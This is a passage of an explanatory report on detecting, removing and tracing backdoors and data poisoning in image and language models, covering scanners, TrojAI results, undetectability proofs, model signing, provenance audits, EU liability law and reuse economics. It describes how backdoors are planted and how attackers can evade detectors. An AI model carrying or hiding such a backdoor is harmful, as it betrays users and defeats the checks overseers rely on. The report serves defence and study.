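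## Testing datasets and models for hidden flaws

Malware scanners examine the other files in a model package, and people who read documents at random will rarely find a few hundred poisoned ones among millions. More specialised tests use a trained model to detect flaws. Each relies on a backdoor leaving a particular kind of trace, and an attacker who knows which kind can often avoid leaving it.

### When the tester has the training data

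An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, before it chooses a label. Suppose a dataset contains pictures of stop signs with yellow notes on them, labelled "speed limit 100". The trained model relies on the notes to give these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs, so the representations of the two groups may differ. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) showed how to use this difference to remove such poisoned pictures.

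The tester trains a model on the suspect dataset, then takes one label at a time. They subtract the label's average representation from each picture's representation *R*(*x*) and find the direction *v* in which the results vary most. Each picture gets the score

((*R*(*x*) − average) · *v*)².

The tester deletes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. In tests on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per label, 250 poisoned pictures could make a model misclassify more than 90% of pictures with the trigger. The retrained model misclassified pictures with the trigger about as often as a model trained on clean data.

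For each label, the method deletes 1.5 times as many pictures as the tester thinks an attacker could have added. With ten labels and a limit of 250 added pictures, it deletes 3,750 pictures, of which at least 3,500 are clean. It would delete just as many from an unpoisoned dataset, so the deletions are not evidence of an attack.

The method works only if the poisoned and clean representations lie far enough apart. If poisoned pictures make up a share *ε* of a label and *σ*² is the most that either group varies in any direction, the researchers can guarantee success when

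(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6*σ*² / *ε*.

The distance has to be about 11*σ* at a poisoned share of 5% and about 77*σ* at 0.1%, so the guarantee becomes harder to meet as the attacker uses less poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models for program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

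An attacker can also make poisoned pictures more similar to clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned pictures that resembled the class on their label. The researchers pointed the detector to the right class, where 100 of the 800 pictures were poisoned, and let it flag 135. In most tests it found none of the poisoned pictures, and in its best test it found almost half.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the same idea. The tester reduces each representation to fewer numbers, then has a program sort the representations for each label into two groups. If the groups are clearly separate, one may be poisoned data. But the program splits any data into two groups, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, and a subtle trigger, such as a single altered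 pixel, may not separate them. The test can also raise false alarms. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean pictures looked more suspicious than sets containing pictures with a trigger.

Both methods need the training data, which firms that download a model rarely get. They also sort examples by label, and most of the text that language models learn from has no labels.

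### Working backwards to the trigger

A tester who has only the model can try to reconstruct the trigger. The best-known method for image models is *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It needs the weights and some clean pictures. For each label, a program looks for a patch that gives every picture that label. It changes a picture *x* to

(1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *p*,

where *p* is a pattern and the mask *m* determines which pixels the pattern covers. The program adjusts both to make the model choose the label, while keeping the mask as small as possible.

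In a clean model, turning any sign into "speed limit 100" should take a large patch. In a model with the yellow-note backdoor, a patch the size of the note is enough. *Neural Cleanse* therefore compares the patch sizes for all labels. Suppose the median is 100 pixels, the median distance from it is 15, and one label needs only 12 pixels. The anomaly score is

(100 − 12) / (1.4826 × 15) ≈ 4,

and the method flags a label above 2.

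This assumes that the trigger is small and always the same. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture, like the one Jin and colleagues used on tissue images, doesn't fit this assumption. Clean models can also fail the test, because ordinary training creates shortcuts that a small patch can exploit.

Triggers are harder to find in language models than in image models, because a program can change a pixel gradually and follow the effect on the output, but it has to replace a word all at once. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

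### Seven years of TrojAI

In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop tests for backdoored models. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which is fast but much less effective on large models. The other, arguably more successful, reconstructs the triggers that activate backdoors.

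The table shows the best results for trigger reconstruction in some of the rounds. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Type of model | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
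| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in pictures | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Network security | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks because every backdoor in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. When testers later ran the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was little better than guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in a question-answering round, where the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. A weak backdoor may still be enough for an attacker if an agent encounters the trigger often enough.

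BAIT, one of the winning methods in the language-model round, looks for the attacker's chosen answer instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of that answer and checks whether the model continues with the same words whatever the prompt. This reduces the search to tens of thousands of starting points, but it works only if the backdoor always produces the same text.

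### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that takes candidate backdoor triggers from the output of the model it is testing. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored language models memorise poisoned training examples especially well.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. On average, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model. The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.

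Next, the scanner puts pieces of these strings, as candidate triggers, in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three signals. The first is attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. The rest of the prompt draws very little on a trigger. The second is that the output becomes more predictable, and the third is that it differs from the output without the candidate. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the strongest signals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

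The researchers tried it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Two came from Hugging Face, and the team had poisoned the other 45 itself. The trigger made 41 of the 47 models produce a fixed hostile sentence and the other six produce insecure code.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
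| gemma-3-270m | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Three other models | Fixed sentence | 5 | 5 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |
| Clean models | None | 13 | 0 |

The scanner caught 88% of the fixed-sentence backdoors and five of the six backdoors for insecure code. BAIT did worse on the same kinds of model, with detection rates between 43% and 92% in the three model families it finished scanning in time.

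Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner has a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it does need some knowledge of the planted behaviour, contrary to what Bullwinkel and colleagues write. Its last step checks either whether the answers all become alike or whether the code contains more security flaws, and the researchers weighted the three signals differently for the two tasks. A backdoor that emails passwords to a stranger would probably need another check. In one of the five insecure-code detections, the scanner also found a scrap of code that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

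Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs a model's weights, so it can't test models offered only as an online service. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, and it may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Nobody has tried it on models that also handle pictures or sound.

Many backdoors also respond to fragments of their trigger, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore fragments. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for leaked poison in a model with a backdoor that makes it talk enthusiastically about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 free outputs was related to that topic. Lazarus, which edits a few neurons, may leave even less to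 find, because the attacker doesn't train the model on a large set of poisoned text.

### Searching when the behaviour is known

A tester who knows which misbehaviour to look for can try possible triggers directly. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to test how well this works. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get round a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

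A cruder method did better. The researchers inserted about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the misbehaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the method requires about 3.6 million answers for each model and behaviour, and the researchers had made sure that the trigger was on the list. Testing pairs of tokens would raise the number of candidates to 576 million.

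Ranking first was not always informative either. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also switched the label to "safe". Hughes and colleagues point out that a model whose label changes this easily is abnormal in itself, and a buyer could reject it without knowing the cause.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out from a model's internal activity which circumstances, such as a statement that the year is 2028, would set off a known behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

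A backdoor may be easier to detect when it activates. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity have detected active backdoors in test models with an AUC above 0.99, without knowing the trigger. Other types of model, or backdoors that an attacker has trained to evade the classifier, might not show the same signs.

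### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that no general test can find every backdoor. One of their theorems covers a tester who can run inputs through a model but cannot see its weights. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester will find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and changes its answer if so. Finding such an input without the attacker's secret key is as hard as forging a signature.

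Their stronger theorem covers a tester who has the weights and the training data. Let *H* be an honestly trained model and *B* a backdoored one. For every test *T* that runs in a reasonable time,

|Pr[*T* flags *B*] − Pr[*T* flags *H*]| is negligible.

The theorem means that any practical test flags clean models as often as backdoored ones. It applies to models built on random Fourier features, in which the first layer's weights are random numbers and training sets only the last layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. The researchers proved a similar result for simple networks with one random hidden layer, under a different assumption.

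Nobody has proved the stronger theorem for language models, whose training adjusts every layer, and Microsoft's scanner did catch some backdoors. But a vendor can't promise a test that works on every model, and a model passing a test doesn't prove that it has no backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may not need to detect a backdoor to make it harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed this for certain tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Their approach builds on an older trick. Suppose the correct answer *f*(*x*) is a linear function of the input, with arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Then, for any random input *r*,

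*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

The user gives the model *x* + *r* and *r*, where *r* is random, instead of the original input *x*, which might contain a trigger. Each of these looks like a random input, so the attacker can't control what the model receives. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result computed from its two outputs is wrong at most 2% of the time, even when *x* contains the trigger. Taking the majority answer from three separate attempts reduces this to about 0.1%.

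The user never learns whether there was a backdoor. The method also depends on the true answers following a simple mathematical rule, which they don't in tasks like reading road signs or holding a conversation. For example, adding random numbers to every pixel in a photograph of a stop sign produces an image that no longer shows the sign.

For language models, researchers have to rely on methods without such guarantees. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, or deleting parts of the network, in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer parts than the model's ordinary abilities do. Removing half of the attention components cut the success rate of backdoors that targeted refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative in tone were harder to remove. After the researchers deleted 90% of the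 network, these backdoors worked more often than before, even though the knowledge score had fallen to the level of guessing.

Targeted latent adversarial training looks more promising. The training program searches for changes to the model's internal numbers that would produce a chosen kind of misbehaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the defender didn't know the trigger. The defender still has to guess what the backdoor does. *Lethe* (2025) instead tries to dilute the backdoor by merging the suspect model with a clean one.

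*From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the defender can use against the backdoor. However, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off the harmful behaviour, so a model that no longer reacts to the planted trigger may still react to others. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

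### One real flag in a thousand

Zeng and colleagues' Lazarus detector has a 91.4% detection rate and a 9.7% false-positive rate. The rarer the edits it looks for, the less useful it is to a model hub. Nobody knows how many public checkpoints contain such an edit. If one in 10,000 did and a hub scanned a million, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints, along with about 97,000 clean ones.

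| | Altered checkpoints | Clean checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | About 91 | About 96,990 |

Only about one flag in 1,060 is correct. If an expert spends two hours on each flag at $100 an hour, the hub pays $19.4 million to find 91 of the 100 altered checkpoints, or more than $200,000 for each one found.

The detector's false-positive rate matters far more than its detection rate. Even if it caught every altered checkpoint, only about one flag in 970 would be real. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one flag in 12 would be real. For half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean checkpoint in 11,000. To show that a detector's false-positive rate is that low, its developers would have to test it on tens of thousands of clean models. Zeng and colleagues used 31 in their test, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used 13.

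The hub could have GPT-6 Astra, which catches 72.8% of altered checkpoints and wrongly flags 1.0% of clean ones, recheck the checkpoints that the detector flagged. If its mistakes were independent of the detector's, about one in 15 of the checkpoints flagged by both would actually be altered, and a third of all altered checkpoints would be missed. But Zeng and colleagues based two of the detector's five measurements on what an AI model looked for, so both checks may well be wrong about the same checkpoints.

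Comparing against a trusted original avoids most of this problem. If a checkpoint is supposed to be an exact copy, a checksum reveals any change within minutes and practically never gives a false alarm. A mismatch proves that somebody changed the file or that the download went wrong, but it doesn't prove sabotage.

A fine-tuned checkpoint won't match its original, but the tester can subtract the original's weights and examine only what changed. Many false alarms occur because clean models differ from one another and some have odd neurons from the start. Subtraction removes the odd neurons that were already in the original and leaves any that an attacker has rewritten. Zeng and colleagues recommend this comparison but don't give a detection rate for it.

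Comparing models can also help testers who examine outputs instead of weights. In the Harry Potter experiment, a score based on differences between models ranked the one relevant output second out of 512. A person who read only the top three would have seen this clue alongside two meaningless strings of numbers.

Subtraction is less useful against a backdoor that an attacker planted by further training, because such training can change as many weights as legitimate fine-tuning. The tester also has to know which original model to use, which depends on the publisher naming it truthfully.

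## Records of origin, signatures and legal duties

Users can detect an altered file by comparing a downloaded checkpoint with the original, but only if they know which model is the original and have a genuine copy. Publishers can provide evidence of both with hashes, signatures and records of how they made the model. This evidence identifies a file and its publisher, but it does not show that the file was harmless when the publisher released it.

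### What a hash and a signature prove

Some publishers add cryptographic checksums, also called hashes, to image datasets. The most common kind, SHA-256, is a 256-bit number, whatever the size of the file. Finding another file with a given hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) attempts, so if a download's hash matches the publisher's, the user can be practically certain that it is the same file.

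The user still has to get the publisher's hash from somewhere safe. If it is on the same web page as the model, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem in three steps:

1. The publisher creates a matching pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the other.
2. To sign a file, a program calculates the file's hash and combines it with the private key to make a signature.
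3. The user's program calculates the hash of the downloaded file and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

If a signature check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly this file. That person may have stolen the key, or may have signed a bad file without knowing it was bad. A developer whose training text contained 250 poisoned documents would sign the backdoored weights in good faith, and every user's check would succeed.

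The user also has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets publishers sign models without managing a long-lived key. It ties each signature to the account the signer logs in with and records the signature in a public log. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how this works for models. The publisher of the fake OpenAI privacy filter could have signed it with their own account, and the signature would have been valid. The check would have failed only for users who had told the verification program to expect OpenAI's account.

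### Signing a whole model package

A model package contains many files, and an attacker needs to change only one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, that covers all the files. The signing program lists every file with its hash, then signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file. If someone later adds a line to the chat template, the template's hash no longer matches the list and the check fails.

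This protects users from anyone who alters a package after its release, but not from a malicious publisher. Mir2k, who hid malware in GGUF files, changed the templates in their own repositories and could have signed the new versions. The format can cover datasets as well as models, but when it came out in June 2025, fields for the sources of training data were only planned.

NVIDIA signs each model version in its NGC catalogue this way. Signing was rare on Hugging Face in 2023, according to research cited in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). The new format did not exist then, so the rate may have risen since.

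### Where the record breaks

Suppose a software company sells a help-desk assistant. One developer trained the base model on scraped text, another company fine-tuned it on customer conversations, and a volunteer compressed the result to run on cheaper computers. The software company downloaded the compressed copy. To trace the assistant back to its training data, the software company needs a record of each step.

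Models usually lack a record of their training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that only 7.1% listed a training dataset. Even a dataset's name may not establish what a model was trained on if the dataset is a list of web addresses, because the images at those addresses can change.

The link between the base model and the fine-tuned copy is recorded more often, but still for only 29.6% of the models in the audit. Some of the others have no base model because their developers trained them from scratch. Hugging Face also doesn't verify this information, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). The paper mentions Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely copied from another model.

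Compressing a model breaks its record of origin, even when the earlier steps are well documented. Compression rounds the weights to fewer bits, which changes nearly every byte, so the original developer's signature no longer matches the file. Whoever compressed the model can sign the new file, but this proves only who made it. To show that it came from the signed original, someone has to repeat the compression and get the same file.

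In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no weight files. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the software and settings used to make the file. The original weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of them, so in most cases the missing information was a description of the compression process.

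Small details of that process matter because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. Rounding the product from 1.21 to 1.2 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.01. Processors also differ in when they round, and a tiny difference can make the compression program choose a different scale for a whole block of weights.

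Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four Qwen repositories and reproduced only one using the information on the model pages. When they added the right rounding setting and the publisher's exact choice of precision for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor. In a test on one model, the setting that makes different processors agree raised perplexity by only 0.06%. Publishers could therefore make their files repeatable with almost no loss of quality, but they would also have to share their calibration data, because recalculating it from the same text gave slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 parts of the compressed model.

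An exact rebuild exposes a volunteer who tampered with the weights during compression. It does not help if the original weights were malicious, because compressing them without tampering still produces a malicious model.

The last step is building the compressed copy into a product. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as vulnerable. Open-source projects still referred to 3,757 of them (22.1%). The researchers found no evidence that these projects checked where a model came from, and a signature can't protect a project that doesn't check it. "Vulnerable" includes models saved in an unsafe format, so most of these projects may never have suffered an attack.

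### Lists of ingredients

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets, licences and software. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned data, a company with complete lists can search them for every product that used the dataset.

The quality of such lists depends on the information publishers provide. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists scored an average of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness.

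| Information | Share of lists that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

The average score overstates the quality of the documentation, because every list gets 20 points for basic fields that don't describe the model, such as the list's own format and serial number. But no list included a model's intended use, probably because the tool failed to extract it, since many publishers describe intended use on their pages. Popular models seem to be better documented than the rest, since the larger audit found dataset names for only 7.1% of models.

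Dataset documentation has similar gaps. Of 3,338 datasets that *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* traced to models and applications, 34.7% had no README, the file in which a publisher normally describes the data. To help after an attack, the documentation would need to identify each file by its hash and record where it came from, who labelled it and which filters the publisher applied. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a system that creates a signed list during training that includes the datasets' hashes. Such a list is stronger evidence than a form the publisher fills in later.

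### Checking a model's claimed parent

Users can check some claims about origin against the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a model and its parent remain very similar. One measure is the cosine similarity of their weights *w* and *u*,

(*w* · *u*) / (|*w*| |*u*|),

which is 1 if the weights are proportional to each other and close to 0 for most unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool estimates it from samples, without downloading the whole model. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

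In a test with 15 models, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates, and it made no false match in 107 other comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could be as high as about 3%. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes simple comparisons fail. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) developed a score that such changes did not affect in their tests. The score is symmetric, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first.

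If a tester can see only a model's answers, as with a product offered online, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes sending the same prompts to the product and its suspected parent and checking whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. None of these methods reliably detects distillation, because the student model's weights can be entirely different from the teacher's.

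A model with a confirmed parent may still be unsafe. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 524,288 weights from each table it samples, which is about 3% of a table with 4,096 rows and columns. It would probably miss an edit to seven neurons, and such an edit would barely change the result of even a full cosine comparison. But a tester who knows the parent knows which weights to subtract when looking for tampering.

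### Valid records on malicious packages

In June 2026 a worm called Miasma showed that a record of origin can be accurate even when the software is malicious. On 1 June attackers published malicious versions of 32 JavaScript packages under the name of the software company Red Hat. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that the attackers used a compromised GitHub account to add code to the company's repositories. The packages were parts of a Red Hat website and together had about 80,000 downloads a week, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center.

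The malicious Red Hat npm packages "carried authentic provenance signatures", according to Microsoft's *preinstall persistence inside red hat npm miasma credential stealing campaign* (2026). A provenance signature records which repository a package came from and which automated system built it. Both details were correct, because Red Hat's own system had built the packages. A user who checked the signatures would still have installed a program that steals passwords and access keys.

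The worm also used stolen credentials to republish other people's packages with forged records. Two more waves had followed by 5 June, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. Red Hat removed the malicious versions and said its customers did not need to do anything. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with a valid record.

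Miasma attacked ordinary software, but models are exposed in the same way. If an intruder gets into a developer's training system and changes a dataset or checkpoint before the system signs it, the signature will still be valid. Records are still useful after such an attack because they show which system produced the bad files and what else it produced.

### What official bodies recommend

BSI found that security problems arise particularly when several parties exchange models or datasets. Its researchers had earlier advised avoiding outside data and models where possible.

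In guidance from May 2025, US, Australian, New Zealand and British security agencies accepted that organisations will use outside data. They recommended tracking where data came from, checking hashes when storing or moving it, and signing every authorised change. They also suggested asking model suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. This assurance is weak because a supplier that has never checked for poisoned data can honestly give it.

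NIST's 2025 taxonomy mainly classifies attacks and explains the limits of known defences. It also recommends publishing and checking hashes for datasets that users download from the web. The taxonomy is not legally binding.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, the strictest of which apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or border control. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 10 requires the training data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also have procedures covering the data's origin, labelling and cleaning. Article 15 requires security measures against data poisoning and, where appropriate, against tampering with pre-trained components.

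| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 32 | Security that matches the risk when processing personal data | Since 2018 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation and a public summary of the training content | Since August 2025; models already on the market have until August 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Data governance and protection against poisoning | August 2026 in the original Act; the European Commission has proposed a delay |
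| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for people harmed by defective products, including software | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of digital products, including checks on outside components | Mostly from December 2027 |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A provider should check which dates are now in force before relying on the later ones. Data protection law already applies. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text on EU law, notes that data protection law covers both the design of an AI system and its later use.

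The duties for general-purpose models fall on their developers. A company that fine-tunes such a model takes them on only if it changes the model substantially. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used for the original training, which few companies would reach. Developers of free, open models are exempt from much of the documentation unless the models pose a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary of training content. The summary describes the data in broad terms, so it would not help anyone find a few hundred poisoned documents.

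### Who answers for a flaw in a bought model

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system is responsible for the whole system, including any parts it bought or downloaded. Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier of a component promises the information and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that builds a border-control system on a free, open-source image-recognition model has to protect the system against poisoning, but can't use Article 25 to demand help from the model's developer.

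The new Product Liability Directive lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from the company that made it, even if the defect came from someone else's model. They can also claim from the maker of the defective component, but not from someone who released it as free, open-source software outside any commercial activity. The directive covers injury to people and damage to private property and data. It does not cover a company's own business losses, so a firm whose agent leaks its passwords has to rely on its contract with the supplier, and many open-weight models come under licences that offer no warranty.

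A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A court might accept the defence for a backdoor that no existing scanner could find. The defence depends on what could have been known, so a manufacturer that skipped an available test could not argue that it was unaware of the defect.

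## Weighing the saving against the risk

Scans, signatures and contracts reduce the risk of reuse but don't remove it, so an organisation has to decide whether the saving is worth the remaining risk. It can start by comparing costs, but it will need to estimate the chance of a compromise, which is very hard.

### A rule for reuse

Reusing a dataset or model pays if

added chance of compromise × loss < saving − cost of checks.

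Suppose a firm needs 600 examples to train a program that turns questions into database queries. Commissioning them would cost about $60,000, the estimate for SkyRL-SQL, but the firm has found a free dataset that would also do. The other figures here are invented. Checking the free dataset costs $10,000. A compromised model could cost the firm $5 million, because the program can read and change the whole customer database. The highest added risk at which reuse still breaks even is

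($60,000 − $10,000) / $5,000,000 = 1%.

Reuse therefore pays only if it adds less than 1 percentage point to the chance of a compromise. If the firm lets the program read only a copy of the database with the customers' details removed, the possible loss falls to $200,000 and the limit rises to 25 percentage points, although the dataset is no safer than before.

The rule uses the added chance because commissioned data carries a risk too. If that risk is 0.5% and the free dataset's is 1.2%, reuse adds 0.7 points and is still worthwhile, even with $5 million at stake. But the firm saves the money only once, while the risk lasts as long as the model is in use. A dataset that adds half a point of risk a year reaches the 1-point limit in two years.

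A check is worth its price if it reduces the expected loss by at least that much. With $5 million at stake, a $10,000 check has to lower the risk by at least 0.2 percentage points. With $200,000 at stake, it has to lower the risk by at least 5 points, which few checks could do for a dataset that was probably clean anyway. A firm that has already limited the possible damage may have little reason to pay for elaborate scans.

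### Unknown probabilities and shared losses

Firms would have to pool records of about 300 similar cases of reuse with no compromises to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. This assumes that every compromise is discovered. If only one in ten is, they would need about 3,000 cases. Nobody knows what proportion of compromises is discovered, because no record, including the count of five malicious models on Hugging Face, covers undiscovered backdoors. Attackers also choose their targets, so an average over all firms may greatly understate the risk to a bank.

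The rule is still useful when the answer isn't close. Nobody could defend an estimate of 0.8% against one of 1.2%, but most people would accept that a well-documented dataset from a known university raises the risk by less than 25 percentage points.

A single figure for the loss can also mislead. Suppose a compromise costs $100,000 in 19 cases out of 20 and $98.1 million in the twentieth. The average is $5 million, as in the example, but the larger loss would bankrupt a firm with $10 million in assets, so that firm should accept less risk than the rule allows.

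Many firms may also suffer losses at the same time. If 100 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $5 million, and their risks are independent, the chance that ten or more suffer the loss is less than one in ten million. But if they all build on the same base model, and the 1% is the chance that an attacker uses a backdoor in it against all of them, there is a 1% chance that they lose $500 million together. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the shared loss might bankrupt an insurer that could easily cover the independent ones.

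Banerjee, a researcher on AI policy, describes an extreme case in a fictional scenario set in 2028. A foreign intelligence service plants a backdoor in a leading coding model, which then writes slightly less secure code for American users. The developer discovers the backdoor nine months later, and by then nobody can tell which of the code written in the meantime is safe. Banerjee doubts that such an attack would stay hidden, since a backdoor that responds to all American code would probably show up in testing. A rarer trigger would be harder to find but would affect fewer firms.

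### The Gordon-Loeb model

The best-known economic model of security spending comes from two professors of accounting. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should pay to protect a set of information. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra security, and let *L* be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. If the firm spends *z* dollars, the chance of success falls from *v* to *S*(*z*), so the net benefit is

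(*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. In one of their examples, *S*(*z*) = *v* / (0.00001 × *z* + 1), with *v* = 0.5 and *L* = $400,000. Without extra security, the expected loss is $200,000. The best choice is to spend $41,421, which lowers the expected loss to $141,421.

That is about 21% of the original expected loss. For the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. If the free dataset in the earlier example had a 2% chance of causing the $5 million loss, the expected loss would be $100,000, so the firm should spend no more than about $37,000 on security.

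They also found that a firm should not always spend the most where it is most vulnerable, because some information is too expensive to protect. This may apply to text scraped from the web, which can be poisoned from so many places that even heavy spending on filters might lower the risk very little. The firm could get more protection by spending the same money on limiting what the finished model can do.

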